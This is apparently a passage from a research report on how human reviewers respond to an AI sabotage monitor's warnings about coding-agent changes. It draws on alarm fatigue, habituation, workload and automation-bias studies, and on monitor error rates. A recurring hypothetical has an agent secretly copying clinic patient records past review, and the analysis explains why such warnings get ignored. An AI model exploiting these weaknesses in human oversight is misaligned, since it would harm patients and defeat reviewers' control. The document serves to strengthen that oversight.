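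False alarms also reduced the students' reliance on the alarm's silence, as their poorer steering showed. The theory doesn't predict this, because the alarm never missed a problem and the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alarms may disrupt other work. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is poor without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Or people may look at the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alarm faster, although the slow responses are evidence against this.

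Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their experiment without a check, students trusted the green light almost completely whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, no matter how many false alarms they had seen. But the groups with the most false alarms also had the most reliable green lights, which could have hidden any effect of false alarms on trust in the green light. Dixon and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because silence was always correct in the group with false alarms, but it had only about eight students in each group.

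Small numbers of misses can matter too. When Manzey and colleagues' students could check, those whose green lights were right 98% of the time checked almost none of them, while those whose green lights were right 93% of the time checked about 40%. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), students used alarms that missed between about 6% and 31% of events. All the groups did better on the monitoring task than students without an alarm, but the group whose alarm missed the most events had to give the task more attention and did worse on another one.

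Onnasch and colleagues also cite an analysis of 22 studies, which found that automated aids less than about 70% reliable can leave people worse off than having no aid. That figure is not a minimum for precision, because an aid can be reliable overall even when most of its warnings are false. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor with auto mode's error rates classifies more than 99% of actions correctly, but only 17% of its warnings are right.

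### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from working professionals. Air traffic control systems issue a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres, which let the researchers test whether controllers who received more false alerts responded worse to the true ones.

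At air traffic control centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses came later. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between false alerts and actual losses of safe separation between aircraft. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

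This last finding probably explains much of the result. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied 607 conflict alerts for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. At the centres that handle aircraft between airports, they did not respond to 62% of the alerts, and none of those cases led to an operational error. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that controllers watch for conflicts themselves, alongside the alarm. A controller who ignores an alert may already have dealt with the danger, but a reviewer who ignores a warning about the clinic change has usually not found the copied records on their own.

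Precision was also much higher than a sabotage monitor is likely to achieve. Between 42% and 72% of alerts were true, depending on the centre, and Getty and colleagues' participants still answered quickly when only 39% were true. Some air traffic systems have far lower precision. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts classed 313 of 315 alerts from a West African system as false. We can't tell from the American records how controllers respond when so few alerts are true.

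The kind of false alarm may matter as much as the number. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 people in a driving simulator. Two groups received collision warnings that were right only 29% of the time. One group's unnecessary warnings came during visible events that turned out to need no action, such as another vehicle parking, while the other group's came at random. The random false alarms reduced trust and compliance, while the understandable ones increased both. An air traffic conflict alert is similarly understandable when two aircraft are converging but one is about to turn. So is a warning that a code change contacts a new outside address, if the task was to connect the software to a new payment service.

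The air traffic result doesn't rule out rare failures by controllers. The records contained only about 270 true alerts, and the Federal Aviation Administration had commissioned its study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that at least 81% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, and urged the agency to make reducing such alerts a top priority.

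Wickens and colleagues also found that when a conflict was hard to picture from the aircraft's paths, controllers depended more on the system to alert them but complied less with its alerts. A reviewer may be in much the same position when harm is hard to see in the edited lines.

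## How repetition wears down attention to warnings

People also stop responding to warnings that they still believe. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and it sets in whether the earlier warnings were true or false. A reviewer who has seen the monitor's yellow box two hundred times may click past it before taking in the words, yet later sincerely agree that a warning about patient records deserves attention.

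### How habituation differs from distrust

The standard scientific definition of habituation, which dates from 2009 and appears in *Habituation to pain*, excludes any decline in response that comes only from tired senses or muscles. Habituation also differs from habit, which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe as an action that a cue triggers because the action has served a purpose before. Habituation requires no action. The brain filters out something that has had no consequences, and surveys are a poor way to detect this because people aren't aware of it.

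Of the five steps between a warning and a decision, distrust mainly disrupts belief, while habituation disrupts noticing. A run of correct warnings should reduce distrust, whereas a habituated response recovers when the warnings stop for a while or look new, even if the monitor's track record hasn't changed. Habituation is also faster when the stimulus is more frequent, according to the list of standard characteristics in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*.

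In principle, frequent warnings could wear down a reviewer's attention even if every warning were correct. But if sabotage is rare, a monitor with no false alarms would hardly ever warn. Nearly all of a real monitor's repeated warnings are false alarms, so a reviewer who has stopped responding may distrust the monitor, be habituated to its warnings, or both. Distinguishing these explanations takes a carefully designed experiment.

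### Repeated security warnings

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014), in *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood to show which parts of the brain are active. Activity in the brain's visual centres fell sharply as people saw the same security warnings again, and fell less for repeated images of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that this habituation results from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a steep drop in activity at the second exposure and further declines after that.

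Neither experiment could show whether a night's rest reverses the decline. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 15 people spent about half an hour in a scanner on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 20 unchanging security warnings four times each, mixed with warnings whose appearance varied and screens from ordinary software. They saw each image for three seconds and rated how severe its content was. Some of the software screens were new each day, which let the researchers separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness.

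Participants' gaze rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day, but only 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Participants were still doing the task, since they rated nearly every image, and over the week they judged the warnings more severe than the software screens.

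People who look less at a familiar warning may still recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. To test this, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones over 15 weekdays. Each day the students had to install and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but just over a third of the screens included one that the students had been told never to accept, such as recording from the microphone at any time. All the students had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions, and they knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many apps that requested them.

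At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among students whose screen always looked the same and to 76% among those whose screen kept changing.

The students saw fewer than five screens a day on average, so it didn't take a flood of warnings to produce this decline. In the researchers' statistical model, each further screen of unchanging appearance cut the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%. The odds began at about 8 rejections to 1 acceptance. After 70 screens, roughly what a student saw in the whole experiment, they were

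8 × 0.973⁷⁰ ≈ 1.2

or 1.2 to 1, which is a rejection rate of about 54%. This calculation leaves out recovery. In the same model, a day or more without the screens roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next forbidden app.

After the experiment, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones, so they still took the danger seriously. But they may have come to distrust the screens, since nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group with the changing screen kept heeding the warnings much more often. That is a good argument against distrust as the explanation for the 21-point gap between the groups. It doesn't explain the 11-point decline in the group with the changing screen, which could be due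 to habituation, distrust or boredom with the task.

A monitor that posts every warning in the same box puts a reviewer in a similar position. The box appears a few times a day during other work, and only its wording distinguishes a serious warning from a trivial one. People easily miss a change in wording. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its message changed, only 14% noticed at once.

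If reviewers' attention to a monitor declined as much as the students' did, a monitor with auto mode's 83% hit rate and its reviewers would together stop 72% of harmful actions at first and 46% three weeks later. This is only an illustration, because the students had no customers or colleagues to protect and were installing apps they had no reason to want outside the study.

### How routine messages weaken a first warning

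A reviewer may ignore even a monitor's first warning if it resembles the messages other tools post all day. Psychologists call this generalisation, in which habituation to one stimulus carries over to similar ones.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *The Fog of Warnings* on 600 people who sorted online pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a box in the browser showed participants their score, and they had to click to continue. Some participants saw a security message after the first picture, before any score boxes, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

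One of the messages was a request for access to the participant's location, and it looked much like the score box. Based on the published odds, about 25% of people accepted the request when it came first and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. For a request to install a browser add-on, which looked somewhat less like the score box, the figures were about 25% and 39%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Acceptance did not increase significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet.

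Distrust can't easily explain this result, because the participants had seen no earlier security messages in the task. Tiredness is also unlikely, because participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message took about as long to respond when it came fifteenth as when it came first. The researchers could not rule out that people had become absorbed in the sorting or had learned where to click. People said the location request had concerned them more than the score box did, whether the request came early or late.

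A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment that also found this carry-over. Because the process is unconscious, it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a routine notification when they think about it.

In the clinic example, the warning about patient records sits among comments from two or three other tools. If all the tools use the same comment format, the reviewer may have dismissed hundreds of remarks about spelling and code style before this warning appears. A more accurate monitor wouldn't solve that problem, because the repetition comes from the other tools.

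### Hospital alarms that call for no action

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alarms when alarms are frequent, whatever the reason. It has been a concern in hospitals for years because bedside monitors sound constantly and most of their alarms don't matter for patient safety.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly after more alarms that required no action. They recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 children, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. When an alarm that might signal a life-threatening problem sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in.

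The researchers called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done. Only 12.9% of the intensive care alarms and 1.0% of the ward alarms met this definition. In intensive care, about three-quarters of all alarms were correct about the child's condition, but most of those required no action. Similarly, a correct warning about a new outside address requires no action if the task needs that address.

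Nurses responded more slowly to alarms from a child's equipment if it had recently produced many that needed no action. The table shows response times in minutes, estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

| Non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and it doesn't differ significantly from the row above. The average rose on the ward because nurses left some alarms unanswered for a very long time. In the raw data, they answered half of the ward alarms in the bottom row within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes for the top row. But a quarter went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the top row.

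Slower responses could come from habituation or from sensible inference, since a nurse who has found nothing to do after 80 alarms for one child has good evidence that the next will also need no action. A child whose equipment sounds that often may also be sicker, and the nurse may be busy with someone else. Bonafide and colleagues' sample was too small to adjust for such differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises later research by Bonafide's group, in which response also depended on how long nurses had been working, how ill the patient was and how many patients each nurse had.

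The reviewer's task is probably easier than the nurse's in one way, because a code monitor's warning can include the reason it was raised. Most alarms sent the nurse's phone a text message with only a room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go to the room to learn what was wrong.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The most direct evidence about repetition and coding agents comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused the dangerous command. The testers worked in an environment created only for the study. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour the research vendor was measuring. Approving the command was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed.

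Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also counted how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If people had seen only the commands it allowed, they would have stopped six more out of 1,053.

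Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, since the earlier prompts had been harmless. The testers may also have grown tired or impatient, or reasonably concluded that the prompts in this job were safe. Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

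Repetition within the session accounts for only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Some of those 874 may already have been habituated to similar prompts at work. Others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test environment.

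Users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively. But a careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every prompt were harmless, so the approval rate alone can't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of plans, which gives Anthropic's interpretation some support, though a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

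Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. While the checks are off, the user has no chance to notice an unusual prompt.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, flagged sessions are not typical, and users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

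Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. The main limitation for the question of correct warnings, though, is that the dangerous prompt contained no warning. It was the same kind of permission request as the earlier prompts, much like the app store's permission screens. A warning that names a specific danger might hold people's attention for longer, but the experiment did not test one.

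### Whether code reviewers become more lenient

Knowing that an AI system wrote the code can make people more careful at first. *AIDev* (2026), which describes a public collection of agent-written pull requests from GitHub, cites experiments in which developers who knew this searched and validated more, which took more mental effort. Two studies used the collection to see how review changes over time.

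Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. They split each person's reviews by date into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

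The researchers describe the overall shift as small, and even in the last tenth most reviews were not approvals. Average comment length stayed at about 18 words, and vocabulary, technical detail and requests for action did not consistently decline. Less careful reviewing might have made comments shorter or vaguer. A finer analysis found that each reviewer's comments drifted from their earlier ones, but in different directions for different people, which isn't a sign of carelessness.

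Yu and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. Over the same months, approvals of human-written pull requests in overlapping projects showed no upward trend, so the change seemed specific to pull requests by agents.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used a different comparison and reached a different conclusion. The study covered 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents, along with 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. It estimated the effect of agents by subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first:

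effect of agents = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

After projects adopted agents, their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Developers who worked with agents also improved slightly on all three measures of testing and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer, which doesn't suggest a general loss of effort.

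Yu and colleagues measured what happens as a person reviews more agent-written changes, while Awan measured what happens when a project adopts agents, but the results from their controls are still hard to reconcile. If review had become more permissive everywhere, approvals of human-written changes should have risen in Yu and colleagues' study too. The differences in samples and measures may be enough to explain the conflict. It is also possible that developers in the projects without agents were using AI assistants that left no public trace, in which case Awan's study would understate the effect of AI.

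On balance, the evidence that code reviewers habituate to agents' work is weak. It also applies only indirectly to warnings, because neither study recorded how reviewers responded to a monitor, and a reviewer could approve more changes while still stopping at every warning.

Approvals would also rise if agents' code improved, and Yu and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. A reviewer's experience with agents still predicted approval after they controlled for the date, which counts against newer models having improved everyone's results at once. But a team's results can improve with practice, as its members learn which tasks to give an agent and how to word the instructions. Reviewers would then see better changes as they gained experience, and would be right to approve more of them.

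The best test would be to count the defects found after merging, which the AIDev collection doesn't record. The count would need to cover a long period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until AI tools wrote most of their code. If defects per merged change stayed level over that long while approvals rose, better code would be the likelier explanation for the rise. Even then, the count might miss sabotage, because a team records a defect only after someone notices something wrong.

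## How workload and time pressure change the response

A reviewer may notice the clinic warning, understand it and half believe it, but still merge the change because they don't have the 15 minutes it would take to trace the patient records. Of the five steps between a warning and a decision, the cross-check is the one reviewers are most likely to skip when time is short. Reading the warning takes seconds and approving the change takes a click, so only skipping the cross-check would save much time.

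Skipping a check usually does no harm. The reviewer saves 15 minutes immediately, while doing the check helps only if the warning is correct. If 2% of warnings are correct, someone who skips 20 checks saves five hours and has a two-in-three chance (0.98²⁰) of never having skipped one that mattered. If one did matter, the harm may take months to surface, and by then probably nobody will connect it with the skipped check. Busy reviewers therefore come to believe from experience that skipping is safe.

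Time pressure also affects whether a careful reviewer makes a 15-minute check, because the check takes time from other work. That work can be far more urgent an hour before a release, although the danger is the same. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiments, giving students an extra task made checking less common.

### Busy clinicians and crowded screens

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates the effects of a long working day from those of a crowded screen, using three and a half years of records from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Their software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, too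 few to show clearly what made acceptance fall. The clearest results therefore concern the reminders, of which the typical clinician accepted about 19%.

Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept a reminder. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who accepted it the first time.

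Limited time per visit could explain much of the 30% drop, even if clinicians' attention did not decline. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only a fixed number of reminders, adding one per visit lowers the share accepted by about 24% (1 − 3.2 ÷ 4.2), because the same number of acceptances is spread over more reminders.

The lack of a workload effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because appointments per year measure how much clinicians work, not how rushed they are. A clinician who works two rushed days a week has few appointments. The records did not cover time pressure or interruptions. Ancker and colleagues also could not tell which overrides were mistakes, and many overrides of medical alerts are sensible.

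They also looked for habituation by following six newly launched reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, which becomes less useful as the season goes on. But six is a small sample, and these clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been habituated to the format before the new ones appeared.

The finding most relevant to code review comes from a smaller study that Ancker and colleagues cite, in which experts judged which drug interaction warnings clinicians had been wrong to override. The only factor associated with those mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The clinic warning also competes with other tools' comments for the reviewer's attention.

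### Warnings that interrupt other work

People can also respond badly to a warning because they are distracted, even when they have enough time. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which software permissions were malicious, then had them accept or reject permission requests in a brain scanner. They always had about seven seconds to decide. They went against their training 7.4% of the time when the requests were their only task, and 22.9% of the time when they also had to hold a seven-digit code in memory. When the request came just after they had recalled the code, the rate was 8.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no other task.

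The scans suggested that people made more errors because they had trouble recalling which permissions were dangerous. While they held the code in memory, they had less activity in the medial temporal lobe, which people need to recall learned facts. Those with the largest drop in activity also had the largest increase in errors.

A second experiment tested timing in a more natural setting. With help from engineers on Google's Chrome browser, the researchers showed 856 people a message offering to remove unwanted software. The participants were being paid to watch and summarise a short video, and each saw the message at one of nine moments. Between 74% and 87% ignored it when it interrupted what they were doing, compared with 22% to 46% when it appeared between tasks or during a wait. The highest rate was among people copying the code they needed to get paid.

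Jenkins and colleagues counted a click on "Dismiss" as a response, so these percentages measure whether people attended to the message, not whether they followed it. The message also appeared in a corner of a browser during a six-minute job, whereas a warning on a pull request stays on the page until the reviewer gets to it. But a reviewer working out how eleven edited files fit together must remember much more than seven digits, and a warning about one of those files may arrive while they are doing this.

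Someone who opens a new screen may still be in the middle of a task. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that the clinicians interviewed typically dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they open a chart "with a very specific goal". A developer who opens a pull request to answer a colleague's question may likewise dismiss a warning at the top of the page.

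### Expert judgement against a countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week gap, saw an AI's estimate for each image. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a simple cell detector that did well on only about half of the images, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still useful as a test of time pressure on experts.

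The researchers looked for automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. They counted cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for a DNA test, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to support a strong conclusion about that difference.

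Across all the images, the experts leaned on the AI more when they were hurried. The researchers measured this as

reliance on the AI = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|second estimate − AI's estimate| + |second estimate − first estimate|)

which is 0 for an expert who doesn't move and 1 for an expert who adopts the AI's figure. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. Overall, the AI's help still made the experts more accurate, with and without the countdown.

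Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same data and again found that the AI's estimate had more influence under time pressure, while more experienced experts relied on it less. They note that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

These findings don't show which way a hurried code reviewer will lean. The pathologists had one outside opinion, while the reviewer has at least two, because the agent presents the change as finished and the monitor objects to it. A reviewer with no time to look at the evidence must rely on a general impression of either the agent or the monitor. If most of the monitor's past warnings were false, that impression favours merging.

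### The load on code reviewers in 2026

In June 2025, a mid-sized business software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, reports that output per developer reached the target in the tenth month and that the changes had also become larger.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
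|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Based on the shares in the table, the number of changes that no person commented on roughly quadrupled.

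Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and some evidence suggests they weren't careless. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They were also no less likely to receive a human review. Reviewers examined all changes less thoroughly because there were too many of them, and they didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code.

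In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, human review of agent-written changes became more common over roughly the same period. The company had an output target and began to approve some changes automatically, which may explain why human review became less common there.

Surveys suggest that heavier review loads are widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 78% of 239 practitioners reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational company and a survey of 2,590. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and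 those who used AI review tools did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This shift could make reviewers less likely to act on the clinic warning, which concerns a few specific lines of the kind they increasingly leave to tools. It could also make them more likely to act on it, since 56% put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and nobody asked for the patient records to be copied.

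Developers' own accounts are more vivid but less representative. For *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) collected 1,154 online posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", which selects for people with a complaint. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In the blogs and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected, one writer described overloaded engineers as "skimming, not reading", and another felt more drained after reading AI-written code for a few hours than after writing code for twice as long.

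### Why a steady revert rate is weak evidence about sabotage

Despite the thinner review, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

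The revert rate is even less informative about deliberate sabotage. Developers revert a change when something visibly breaks, but the clinic's download function works perfectly. There would be no reverts for sabotage whether reviewers caught every sabotaged change before merging or merged every one without anybody ever finding out.

Sabotage would also be too rare to show up in the revert rate. If 1 in 10,000 of the company's pull requests had been sabotaged, there would have been about 20 in 28 months. Even if the company had reverted all 20, the revert rate would have risen by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

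### An alert budget

The time that reviewers can spend on warnings limits how sensitive a useful monitor can be. Write N for the number of changes a day, r for the share that the monitor flags and t for the hours that each check takes. Then

hours needed per day = N × r × t

Suppose a company's developers produce 200 changes a day and each warning takes 20 minutes to check. If a monitor flags 5% of changes, reviewers get 10 warnings a day, which take 3.3 hours to check. Raising the rate to 20% increases this to 40 warnings and 13.3 hours.

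Even the larger figure is feasible in principle. At 44 changes a month each, about 95 developers would produce 200 changes every working day. If each reviewed for eight hours a week, the middle of the range that Newman and colleagues report for the median developer, together they would have about 150 hours of review a day. Checking every warning would take less than a tenth of that time. But ordinary review already fills those hours, so the company would have to decide what to give up, and a single reviewer with a full queue can't make that decision for everyone.

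If the company sets aside H hours a day, its reviewers can check every warning only as long as

r ≤ H ÷ (N × t)

With four hours, the limit is 12 warnings a day, or 6% of changes. When sabotage is rare, this effectively caps the false alarm rate. Staying under the cap means setting the monitor to warn only on stronger evidence, so it misses more harm.

The two passes of Claude Code's auto mode illustrate the trade-off between catching harm and limiting reviewers' workload, if their error rates for single actions are applied to whole changes. The quick pass catches 93.4% of harm but would raise about 17 warnings a day, which would take 5.7 hours to check. The full system would raise fewer than one a day and catch 83%. With four hours a day, reviewers could check all of the full system's warnings and about two-thirds of the quick pass's other warnings, which would bring the share of harm caught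 to about 90%. With two hours, the share would be about 86%.

A monitor that raises more warnings than reviewers have time to check can do worse than a less sensitive one. The next table illustrates this with invented hit rates. It assumes that reviewers have four hours a day, pick warnings at random until the time runs out, and merge whatever they haven't checked. It also assumes that a check always exposes the harm.

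| Share of changes flagged | Monitor's hit rate | Hours needed | Share of warnings checked | Share of harmful changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 3.3 | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 85% | 6.7 | 60% | 51% |
| 20% | 95% | 13.3 | 30% | 29% |

The company stops the least harm when it uses the most sensitive monitor, even though that monitor finds the most. Ranking the warnings would reduce this effect. If the monitor could put its most suspicious cases first, reviewers would spend their four hours on those, and the extra warnings at the bottom of the list would take up no time unless reviewers felt obliged to read them.

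The share of changes that a monitor can flag without exceeding the budget also falls as output grows. At the company with the doubling target, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5. If each reviewer's time for warnings stayed the same, that share would have halved, from 6% to about 3% in this example. The company would have had to make the monitor less sensitive while its reviewers were reading less of the code themselves.

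Averages understate the problem, because warnings don't arrive evenly. A monitor that raises an average of 10 warnings a day will raise more than 12 on about one day in five, if each change is equally likely to trigger a warning. On those days, the reviewers must either leave some changes until the next morning or merge them unchecked.

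## When trust in the agent and passing tests outweigh the warning

Even a reviewer with time to spare may merge the clinic change, because the warning is only part of the evidence. The tests pass and the agent's description is tidy. The reviewer may also have used the agent every day for months without trouble, while the monitor is new and most of its warnings so far have been false. In that case, the reviewer may read the correct warning, weigh it against everything else and conclude that the monitor is wrong again.

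Automation bias is the habit of accepting a system's output without looking for evidence. It is closely related to complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners.

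### Following an aid against better evidence

Automation bias can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because an automated aid didn't report it. It can also cause commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's advice even though other information shows that the advice is wrong. If the agent is the aid, merging the clinic change despite the warning is a commission error.

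Skitka measured both kinds in *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick, reporting landmarks on a map and responding to gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

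Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. Depending on the aid was sensible on average, but it made students much less accurate on the few occasions when the aid failed. A reviewer who depends on a good coding agent is in a similar position.

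The students did not think the aid was infallible. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. This general doubt was evidently not enough to make them look at the gauges each time.

In another experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, in which they followed wrong instructions. Neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member. Teaching students about omission and commission errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider research that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

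Professional pilots also made these errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers observed them on simulated flights in aircraft with computerised cockpits. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer who merged the clinic change might likewise sincerely remember checking where the records go.

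### When the agent and the monitor disagree

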